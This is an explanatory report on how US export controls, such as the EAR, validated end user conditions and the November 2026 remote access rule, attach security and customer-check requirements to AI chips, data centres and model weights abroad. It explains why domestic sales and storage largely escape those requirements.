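# Security requirements for AI chips, data centres and model weights inside the United States

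## What is there to protect, and from whom?

Security requirements for AI chips, data centres and model weights oblige whoever holds these things to guard them against theft and misuse. In the United States, such requirements have developed largely in export law. The US government can make a foreign buyer of advanced AI chips accept conditions on where the chips are kept, who may use them and how the buyer guards the building. Export law generally imposes no such conditions when an American company buys the same chips for a site in Texas, because a sale inside the country is not ordinarily an export. It also generally imposes none when a developer copies a trained model from one American site to another.

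The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern sending "dual-use" goods, software and technology (those with both civilian and military uses) abroad or releasing them to foreign persons. The EAR rest on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, which ties national security to American leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. BIS brought advanced computing chips under control in October 2022 because, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), AI models trained on such chips can help a rival improve its weapons and surveillance. In January 2025 BIS moved to extend the EAR to large clusters of chips and to the weights of certain advanced AI models.

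Chips and model weights can be lost in quite different ways, so what a holder in the United States must do to protect them depends on which it holds.

### Chips and clusters

An AI accelerator is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers and add up the results very fast, by performing many of these steps at once. The neural networks behind current AI spend most of their computing time on this arithmetic. Many accelerators descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and engineers still call them GPUs. A widely used example is the H100, designed by the American company NVIDIA and built around "tensor cores", which are circuits devoted to this arithmetic (NVIDIA, 2022). NVIDIA has since released faster chips, but the H100 remains a convenient unit for measuring computing capacity.

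No single chip can train a leading model in a useful amount of time. RAND, an American research organisation, cites an estimate in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, or thousands of years on one chip. Developers therefore connect thousands of accelerators into a training cluster, where each chip works on a share of the job and keeps exchanging results with the others. NVIDIA lists the H100 in servers of four or eight chips, with links that carry 900 gigabytes a second between them. Its 2022 design allowed further switches to join up to 256 chips across 32 servers in the same way, and slower networks connect these groups. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that most of the traffic in a training cluster runs between machines inside it, so it never crosses the outer boundary where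 conventional security tools inspect traffic.

Export controls need a number for how powerful a chip is. The EAR use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses to represent each value. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100, but NVIDIA's datasheet notes that this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut available when a network contains zeros in a regular pattern. The speed without sparsity is half as high, and the TPP calculation uses that lower speed. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, lists it as 989.4 trillion. Multiplying 989.4 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830, or roughly 16,000. The chip does twice as many 8-bit operations a second, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains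 nothing by quoting the 8-bit speed instead.

An applicant for an export licence also adds up the TPP of every chip in each export item, according to the EAR text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters. An eight-chip H100 server therefore has a total TPP of about 127,000. A version of BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* dated February 2025 let exporters send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without an individual licence.

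### The parties in a data centre

Several companies may be involved in a single data centre. The chip seller supplies the accelerators, often through a firm that assembles them into servers, and may continue to update their firmware, the low-level software that runs them. A property company may own the building and its power and cooling systems without ever handling the servers. The operator runs the site and employs the guards and technicians. A cloud provider owns servers and rents out computing time on them. A tenant rents either floor space for its own machines or computing time on someone else's. The model developer trains the model and owns the weights. One company can fill all of these roles, or a different company can fill each.

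The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, analysed only the simplest arrangement, a data centre with one owner and one tenant that exists to train leading models. It warned that the security problem multiplies as other kinds of ownership and use come in. This happens once training ends and the finished model is run to answer requests, which is called inference. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of accelerators, notes that inference takes place on rented chips and in shared data centres in many locations. A developer that relies on these facilities depends on the provider's security. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on tampered models, says that one overlooked entry point at a provider can give an intruder a way to its customers' weights.

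A security requirement has to state who is responsible for meeting it. The developer knows what the weights are worth, but the building where they are stored may belong to another company, which controls physical access and may not know what is on the disks.

### Weights and checkpoints

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer chooses the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's calculations, and the cluster then adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well. The result is a very large file, which RAND puts in the terabytes for leading models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one terabyte of weights would need thirteen of them, more than an eight-chip server holds. When a model of that size is running, its weights are spread across the memory of many chips at every site that serves it.

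During long training runs, the developer's software saves the model's weights to storage at intervals so that training can resume after a breakdown without starting again. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. The Foundation for American Innovation describes checkpoints as both a means of recovery and a portable copy of the model, and it found that existing security standards do not cover them well enough. If a developer guards only the final file, a thief can still get a nearly finished model by taking a late checkpoint.

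A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. According to RAND, a thief needs only two more things to use it: enough computing power for inference, and the model's architecture, which an expert may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Both kinds of cost have changed since, but the gap between them makes theft worthwhile. Because the owner still has its own file, it may not notice the theft. It cannot recall the copy, and it can monitor use only on its own servers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip out the model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale.

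The size of model weights makes them somewhat easier to protect, since RAND considers terabytes easier to monitor and block on the way out than a small file. The know-how behind a model is much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can gather weights on a few secured servers, whereas the techniques are in code, messages and the heads of staff. A rule on weights would not cover most of that know-how.

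It would also leave out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, securing particular copies no longer has any value, as RAND observes. Security requirements for weights thus concern closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private and let customers use the models only through a service the developer controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, finds that closed models are more capable on average. According to the same review, stolen closed weights would probably carry risks similar to those of open weights, potentially without any of the mitigations.

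### Four threats

Theft of weights means copying a closed model's weights without permission. RAND counted 38 ways to do this, and they extend well beyond hacking. They include deceiving an employee into giving up a password, exploiting a less secure copy, bribing staff, tampering with a supplier's code and physically breaking in. A rule against theft must limit who and what can read the weights, and require monitoring for large outflows of data.

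Chips are diverted when a buyer takes delivery lawfully and then passes them, perhaps through a chain of resellers, to someone whom the law bars from having them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats this as a problem of knowing reliably where advanced chips are, and proposes that states monitor shipments, keep inventories and use chips that can report their location. An inventory can reveal diversion because the chips are missing afterwards, but it cannot reveal the theft of weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Even flawless network security would not stop a data centre from selling its old servers to a smuggler.

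A foreign adversary may not need to possess the chips, because it could rent access to them. BIS holds that China wants both advanced chips and supercomputing capacity to build AI models for military use, and cloud providers rent out capacity to anyone who can pay. With this kind of remote access, the chips stay in the data centre and the customer signs in with a valid account, so locks and encryption do not prevent it. Encryption may even make it harder to detect, since a system that hides customers' work from the provider also hides an adversary's. A rule would need to make the provider find out who the customer is, including who is behind any shell company, and perhaps what the customer is doing with very large amounts of computing.

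Sabotage aims to damage a model or the machines, and may involve no theft. An intruder could corrupt a training run, alter the weights, or plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. The *TrojAI* report lists several forms of tampering that the victim might not detect immediately. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a wider range, from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. They argue that rival states will use or threaten such means against any project that seems about to give one country dominance. That forecast is disputable, but even if it is wrong, a rival might want to spoil a costly training run. Defences against sabotage include integrity checks on data and checkpoints, spare capacity and physical protection. These only partly overlap with defences against theft. RAND left the integrity and availability of models outside its study,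 so a company could meet all of its recommendations on theft and remain exposed to sabotage.

These threats reinforce one another. Stolen weights are of little use without chips to run them, so access to diverted hardware or a rented cluster makes the weights more valuable.

### Criminals, insiders and states

The attackers in the RAND report range from opportunistic criminals seeking money to well-resourced state operations, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Criminals can extort a company or sell what they steal, and their tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Chip smugglers also want money, but their methods have more to do with trade than with computing.

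Insiders already have a badge and a password. Some act from a grievance, while others work for an outsider who has bribed them, blackmailed them or got them hired for the purpose. The specialists RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A rule that requires only defences against outsiders, such as firewalls and fences, does not address that risk.

States can do everything the other attackers can, and more. Of RAND's 38 routes, eight are probably out of reach for ordinary criminals and lone insiders but feasible for the two most capable classes of attacker. A state can also reuse the tools it built for one operation, so each further attack costs far less than the first. To convey the scale of state operations, RAND cites 231 cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011, and a remark by a director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000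 hackers.

How often a state would succeed against an AI company is much less certain. RAND based its scores on the judgement of 32 interviewees, who disagreed most about the strongest attackers. The public record cannot settle the question either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

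## Why is a chip sale inside the United States not an export?

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) deal with chip diversion by requiring a licence for certain movements, which they classify as export, reexport or transfer (in-country). Each definition involves a foreign place or a foreign person, so the sale of a rack of accelerators by a dealer in Dallas to a data centre in Abilene meets none of them.

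BIS still has jurisdiction over that rack, because section 734.3 of the EAR makes almost everything located in the United States "subject to the EAR". But an item with that status needs a licence only where some other part of the rules requires one, as BIS cautioned in an older version of the Code of Federal Regulations. For chips, those other parts nearly always apply only to one of the three movements.

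### The definitions

Section 734.13, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives "export" three meanings. The ordinary meaning is a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner, including in a passenger's suitcase. The second, called a deemed export, is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The third is a transfer of ownership, control or registration of certain kinds of spacecraft by someone in the United States to a foreign buyer, wherever the spacecraft is. BIS can evidently write a rule that treats a change of owner alone as an export, but it did not write one for chips.

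Deemed exports do not cover hardware. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform*, where ECRA's definitions appear, divides items into commodities, software and technology. A chip is a commodity, while technology includes the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the chip's design files. A company in Virginia that gives those files to a Chinese engineer on a work visa has made an export to China, but it does not make an export by giving her the chip.

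Seeing the hardware does not necessarily release the technology inside it, either. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted a foreign national's visual inspection of American equipment as a release. BIS rewrote the definitions in 2016, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the agency's explanation that a brief look at an item may reveal nothing about the underlying technology. A foreign technician can therefore walk past the racks in a data centre without causing an export.

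Under ECRA, a company is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there, regardless of who owns it. A Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is therefore a US person. An individual can be both a foreign person and a US person, because ECRA's export-control provisions treat anyone physically in the United States as a US person. The engineer on the work visa is both, so other people can make a deemed export to her and BIS can restrict some of her own activities.

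The other two movements take place entirely abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses *reexport* for shipments from one foreign country to another and for releases of technology to people from a third country. It uses *transfer (in-country)* for a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country". The second name is misleading because, in ordinary English, a sale from Dallas to Abilene is also a transfer within a country. BIS tells companies explicitly that an in-country transfer occurs outside the United States.

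### What Congress gave BIS to control

BIS could not bring domestic sales under control just by rewriting its own definitions, because Congress put the central ones in the statute. ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer uses the word "means", which normally makes a definition complete, and it too requires the country to be foreign. The definition of "export" uses the looser word "includes", followed by two examples, one involving a departure from the country and the other a foreign recipient. A lawyer could argue that "includes" leaves room for other kinds of export, but a sale between two American companies has neither of these features.

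Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, the President uses ECRA to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, whoever carries it out. The President also uses it to control what US persons do, anywhere in the world, in connection with a short list of subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, factories for the precursors of chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and the military, security and intelligence services of other countries. The list does not include data centres or AI.

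The same provision also has broader language. When using this authority, the President must protect American technological advances against unauthorised transfers to foreign persons, including those in the United States, and must strengthen the country's industrial base. Congress attached these duties to the exercise of the powers it had already listed, so they do not clearly create a duty to guard chips in Texas. A rule about door locks at a domestic data centre, for example, does not obviously exercise either power.

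### One rack, five transactions

The table applies the rules as of early December 2026 to a rack with four of the eight-chip H100 servers, which has 32 chips and a total TPP of about 507,000. It assumes that nobody involved knows of any violation. The rack is subject to the EAR in every row, but only some of the transactions need a licence.

| What happens to the rack | Do the EAR require a licence? | Deciding provision |
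|---|---|---|
| A dealer sells it to an American operator in Texas | No. The rack stays in the country, so there is no export | § 734.13(a)(1) |
| A dealer sells it to a Chinese company's American-incorporated subsidiary in Virginia | No. Deemed exports exclude hardware, and licensing by headquarters applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers | § 734.13(a)(2); § 744.23(a)(3) and § 742.6 |
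| A dealer ships it from Texas to Malaysia | Yes, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files reports | § 734.13(a)(1); § 742.6 |
| The Malaysian buyer resells it within Malaysia | Yes, with the same exception. The end user changes, so this is a transfer (in-country) | § 734.16; § 742.6 |
| An operator keeps it in Virginia and rents it remotely to a company in China | Generally no. The customer receives a service and no item. Restrictions on US persons may still apply | § 734.13(a); § 744.6 |

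The Malaysian entries rest on a new licence requirement, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). From 19 November 2026, it applies to advanced chips going to or moving within Malaysia and four other countries. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports on the parties, the product and the quantity. The rule therefore gives BIS a record when an American cloud company installs the rack in Kuala Lumpur, but not when it installs the same rack in Texas.

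Export controls still apply to a chip after it has left the United States. ECRA applies to foreign persons as well as American ones, so the Malaysian reseller needs a licence even if no American takes part in the deal. The controls can apply even without a sale. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats a switch from a permitted end use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the chips do not move. The same switch by an operator in Texas would not be an in-country transfer, because the term covers only changes within a foreign country.

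Remote rental is harder to fit into the definitions because no item moves. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user (quoted by WilmerHale). If the Chinese customer downloaded controlled technology from the Virginia servers, that would be an export, but renting the computing time would not.

BIS departed from this advice in its November 2026 rule on remote access. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, but it requires a licence only for chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers (in-country), and the Virginia rack has gone through none of these. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) accordingly advises companies that own, finance or supply data centres outside the United States. One rack would also fall short of the rule's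 threshold, since it takes 24 racks of this size to exceed 12 million TPP.

### A seller who knows where the chips are going

The Texas sale can be illegal if the dealer knows that the buyer means to smuggle the rack to China. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), makes it unlawful to sell, finance, store, transport or otherwise service an item with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. The prohibition also covers "transfer", which includes movements inside the United States, according to a glossary entry in the University of Washington's *Transfer*. The dealer, the bank that lends the purchase price and the haulier who drives the rack to the port could all break the rule without leaving Texas if they knew of the plan.

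Deliberate ignorance is a poor defence because, since 1996, the EAR's definition of knowledge has included having reason to know something and being aware that it is highly probable. Morgan Lewis reports that BIS relied on this wider definition in a July 2025 settlement that imposed a $140 million penalty on an exporter, the first settlement of its kind. That case concerned exports, but the same definition applies to a domestic seller under General Prohibition 10.

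BIS has also published a list of warning signs, or "red flags", for people who sell advanced chips. They include a customer who will not say where its parent company has its headquarters, an unknown installation address, and a data centre that cannot show it has the power, cooling or floor space to run the chips. BIS wrote the list with exports in mind, but the sign about power and cooling would be just as useful for sales inside the United States, because someone who orders 32 H100s for a building without a suitable electricity supply probably does not plan to run them there.

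General Prohibition 10 applies only when there is a violation and somebody knows of it. Suppose thieves steal a rack from a poorly guarded site in Texas, and it turns up months later in Shenzhen. The thieves have broken export law, but the site's operator has not, unless it knew or had reason to know that this would happen. The prohibition gives American sellers a strong reason to look into their buyers, but it does not require those buyers to guard what they have bought.

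### Helping a foreign military from Virginia

The operator that rents out the Virginia rack could still face restrictions because it is a US person. BIS can restrict the help that US persons give to foreign military, security and intelligence services, whether or not any item moves. Congress added "security" to that part of ECRA's list in December 2022, so it has been willing to extend the list.

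In May 2025 BIS applied this kind of reasoning to computing power. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises a policy statement about cloud providers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Supplying such a provider with advanced chips or services is a red flag for uses in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement covers providers "wherever located", which on its face includes a provider in Virginia.

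A red flag is a reason to inquire further, but it does not by itself create a licence requirement. The Virginia operator may generally go ahead if the customer turns out to be an online retailer training a shopping assistant, but not if it turns out to be an arm of Chinese military intelligence. ECRA's list of activities concerns weapons and state services, so ordinary commercial training does not fall under it.

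### Rules that follow the buyer's headquarters

The oddest result in the table is that the Virginia subsidiary's Chinese parent has no effect on whether the sale needs a licence. If the same company took delivery in Singapore, its parent would determine whether a licence was needed.

Since 17 November 2023, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule has required a licence to export, reexport or transfer (in-country) advanced chips for any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group is the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Without such a rule, a Chinese company could avoid a ban on shipments to China by having a subsidiary take delivery in another country.

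In January 2025 BIS moved the part of the 2023 requirement that covers the most powerful chips, including H100s, from section 744.23 to section 742.6 of the EAR. There it became part of a worldwide licence requirement under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's framework for rationing chips among countries. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that framework. Exporters were then unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied to the most powerful chips or only to the weaker class, which BIS had left in section 744.23, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

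In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026), BIS said that the licence requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule and the non-enforcement policy had never covered it. BIS added that, until further notice, bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

Many chips may have been sold by then. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports officials' concern that companies such as Alibaba could legally buy servers with Blackwell chips, a newer NVIDIA generation than the H100, through subsidiaries outside China. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, went further and inferred from the guidance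 that American firms had made illicit sales. BIS's own position supports FDD's reading, since a sale without a required licence is unlawful even if the regulator has been unclear. However, FDD concedes that the number of chips is unknown, and the surge in orders to Southeast Asia that it cites coincided with a boom in data centre construction there.

The guidance does not cover the Virginia subsidiary, because it applies only to exports. BIS gives its scope as "all destinations outside the United States" and does not mention subsidiaries inside the country. The opening sentence, which says a licence is necessary even for Chinese-headquartered entities located outside the embargoed countries and Macau, therefore does not extend to Virginia. A dealer who sells the rack to a subsidiary inside the United States needs no licence, and the headquarters rule does not even require the dealer to find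 out who owns the buyer.

The parent company matters again once the rack leaves the country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS stated in November 2026 that a chip can be "for" a Chinese-headquartered company even when someone else takes delivery. This is the case if such a company buys the chip, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of the receiving data centre's computing capacity. So if the Virginia subsidiary buys the rack and sends it to an independent data centre in Malaysia, the shipment needs a licence. BIS said the rule had always meant this and advised companies in violation to come forward.

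### Why Congress drew the line at the border

Congress wrote ECRA mainly to stop American goods from strengthening other countries' armed forces, without needless cost to American business. Under the statute's policy provisions, the Bureau of Industry and Security may use export controls only after full consideration of their economic impact and only to the extent necessary, which for national security means restricting exports that would contribute significantly and harmfully to another country's military potential. A rack of AI chips that stays in Texas under American control adds to American capacity, which the same provisions treat as a national security interest in its own right. Even for goods that go abroad, the trade-off between security and export competitiveness has made controls controversial for decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control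 System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2019). Requiring a licence for every domestic sale would impose that cost on transactions that ordinarily do not cause the harm ECRA is meant to prevent.

Congress also had other law to rely on for foreign ownership inside the United States. ECRA's policy provisions describe export controls as a complement to the rules on foreign direct investment in the country. Those rules cover investments rather than purchases of goods, so a Chinese company can expect a review if it takes over an American chip designer but may well avoid one if it sets up a US subsidiary and orders servers.

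This arrangement makes good sense as protection against machines leaving the country, but less sense against remote access or the theft of weights, since neither requires moving a machine.

Export licensing is also basically a way of deciding who may receive an item, where and for what purpose. How the recipient guards the item is a condition of getting the licence. For example, a rule on chip sales to China in the Federal Register (2026) makes approval depend on the recipient screening its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that applicants must also describe the physical security of the recipient's facility. BIS can require this because applicants need a licence that it is free to refuse.

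An American operator needs no such permission to buy chips for use in Texas, so BIS has no occasion to ask about its guards or customers. Extending the headquarters rule to domestic sales would stop the Virginia subsidiary from buying the rack without a licence, but the Texas operator would pass the test because of its ownership and would still not have to secure its loading dock.

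## What security conditions has Washington attached to chips and weights sent abroad?

Between 2024 and 2026 BIS tried two ways of using its licensing power to set conditions for foreign data centres: approving a data centre's security in advance, and making sellers and operators find out who would use the chips. By early December 2026 it had abandoned advance approval and relied largely on customer checks.

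### Approving a data centre in advance

Under ordinary licensing, exporters may need a series of licences to supply a single data centre. From 2 October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let a data centre apply once to become a "validated end user" (VEU). Exporters could then send an approved data centre advanced chips and other controlled equipment without a licence for each shipment. BIS already ran a similar programme for companies in China and India. The data centre version was open to operators in countries where the most powerful chips needed a licence, except countries under an American arms embargo.

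BIS meant the offer for operators that "implement certain security measures". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* records BIS's promise of high physical and cyber standards at sites housing advanced AI. An approved operator could move the chips within the country only to another of its own approved locations, so it needed further authorisation to sell old servers to another company there.

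### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, rewrote the programme as part of a much larger scheme. The rule required a licence worldwide for the most powerful chips, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, and capped the quantity for many other countries. It also controlled the weights of certain closed models.

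VEU status let a large operator build in those other countries without seeking a licence each time. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes the two kinds that BIS created. A company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could become a universal VEU and build data centres almost anywhere under a single authorisation. A national VEU could build only in specified locations and up to a specified scale. A national VEU from outside the allied group also needed its government to have an arrangement with Washington.

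Universal VEUs could place no more than 25 per cent of their computing power in countries outside the United States and the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with 400,000 H100s, for example, would have needed to keep at least 200,000 in the United States and could have sent no more than 28,000 to India.

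In return for this freedom, a VEU accepted the conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. Its data centres had to meet the requirements associated with FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the federal programme for approving cloud services, plus nine further controls from the federal catalogue that FedRAMP draws on. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. The server rooms could have no windows. The VEU needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion-detection system around the perimeter, with a response time of 15 minutes. It also had to follow parts of a Defense Department building standard, prepare for attempts to seize its chips, and install hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering.

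Advanced model weights had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. To limit how fast the weights could leave, BIS also required the operator to review every interface that gave access to them, work out how much output each one needed, and cap it at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, the interface could offer only a few well-defined functions, such as answering requests. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months means copying about 63 kilobytes a second. Most ordinary network connections are faster than that, so the stricter treatment would have applied to many interfaces.

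A VEU had to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the site or its systems, and run a programme for detecting insider threats. It could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. It also had to run extra checks on former employees of companies headquartered in those countries, to look for continuing ties.

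A VEU also had to show BIS that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in the embargoed countries, and that no one in those countries controlled or influenced it. It had to agree a shipment plan with the chip supplier, keep a chain of custody, inspect the chips on arrival, and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. Twice a year, it had to tell BIS how many chips each facility held. BIS could audit the VEU's records and sites, and could revoke its status if it failed to comply.

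The EAR's list of controlled items had a separate entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, which covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Performing that many would take 10,000 H100s nearly four months at their full 16-bit speed. A VEU could store such weights in the United States or an allied country without meeting any special storage conditions. In other permitted countries, the facility's owner or operator had to come from the United States or the allied group, and the facility had to meet the conditions on buildings, networks and staff. These rules did not prevent a developer from deliberately publishing its weights.

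### Did the conditions apply at American sites?

On paper, some of these conditions also applied inside the United States. The conditions on ownership and Chinese equipment covered the whole company, including its parents and subsidiaries, so an American validated end user (VEU) would have had to meet them at home too. The limits on a company's computing power abroad depended on its total computing power, including the chips it held in the United States.

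It is less clear whether the requirements for guards, windows and network security applied to sites in the United States. BIS required the physical measures at "all VEU data centers" and made no exception for American sites. Read literally, the rule would have made an American cloud company that became a VEU so it could build in India guard its Virginia sites to the same standard.

There are two good reasons to doubt that reading. BIS created the programme to authorise shipments to sites abroad. The condition on storing weights also requires the building, network and staff measures only at facilities outside the United States and the allied group. If a VEU already had to apply those measures at every site it owned, this requirement would have added something only when the VEU used another company's building. The text therefore leaves the question open. BIS never had to answer it, because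 it stopped enforcing the rule eight months before the measures' compliance date of 15 January 2026.

Even on the literal reading, a company would have accepted the conditions at home only because it wanted to build abroad, so a developer with all its chips in Texas had no reason to apply for VEU status. BIS did show some concern for equal treatment in separate conditions on what VEUs could let customers do. It let VEUs rent out chips for inference and said it would restrict this only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing resources in the United States.

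According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff in May 2025 not to apply the AI Diffusion Rule while it remained in the EAR. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, and Holland & Knight list the control on weights and the data centre VEU programme among the parts removed. The simpler 2024 version of the programme therefore ended along with the more elaborate 2025 version.

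### Sales to China

While the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but unenforced, BIS wrote security terms into a rule for China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences for advanced chips going to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, falls within these limits, as does AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of 20,919 is just under the maximum.

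To get this treatment, the exporter must describe the customer checks and physical security measures the Chinese recipient has adopted. The application must also state that the facility will manage and limit the computing it rents out, for both training and inference. It must list any remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm they are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

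These terms are looser than they first appear. BIS asks for "sufficient security procedures", but its explanation of the rule includes no standard comparable to FedRAMP High and no response time for guards, so much depends on what officials accept in each case. The laboratory test covers only the chips, not the building they are going to. Several other conditions protect American customers' supply. For example, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

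### The United Arab Emirates

BIS took a different approach to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), exempting recipients it trusts from the licence requirement. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July 2026. It lets UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies (G42 and Core42) and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, receive advanced chips without a licence. Everyone else in the country still needs a licence or a place on the approved list. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process for joining that list "undefined".

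BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's own export controls, its military ties with the United States, and the BIS officer stationed there to watch for diversion, but did not cite a security standard for data centres. The rule makes it easier for the American companies to bring in thermal-imaging cameras and other security equipment for their sites, but BIS did not present such equipment as a condition of approval. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), the arrangement also rests on the UAE's commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

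According to Covington, the approval of the two Emirati companies will expire on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies by then. BIS apparently treats nationality as a sign of trustworthiness, although nationality is weak evidence of how well a company guards its servers. Individual licences for Gulf buyers may contain stricter terms, but BIS does not normally publish them.

### The remote access rule

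None of these measures dealt fully with Chinese companies that rented chips in other countries. After BIS tightened its controls in 2023, these companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but seemed free to rent time on them. National Law Review (2026) connects demand for rented chips with the growth of data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours. BIS responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the EAR.

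The new section requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country. The test is again where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. In H100s, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

This is roughly 95 servers of eight chips each, or five of NVIDIA's newer GB200 racks, which hold 72 chips each. The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP applied to chips shipped, whereas the new threshold applies to the computing that restricted customers can use. A data centre with 100,000 H100s does not reach the threshold if all its customers are Japanese.

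Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings. BIS adds together the capacity at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share computing work, whether the link is physical or purely digital. Suppose a provider offers a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, and runs the two sites as one pool. Neither site would reach 12 million TPP alone, but together they provide about 12.7 million.

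A smaller arrangement may still need a licence if the customer uses more than half of a site's capacity, a test that BIS reads into its 2023 rule. If the Malaysian site held only 600 H100s, the same customer's 400 would be well below the new threshold but would make up two thirds of the site's capacity.

#### Checking the customer's customers

Chip sellers must now look beyond the buyer and obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether people or companies in an embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

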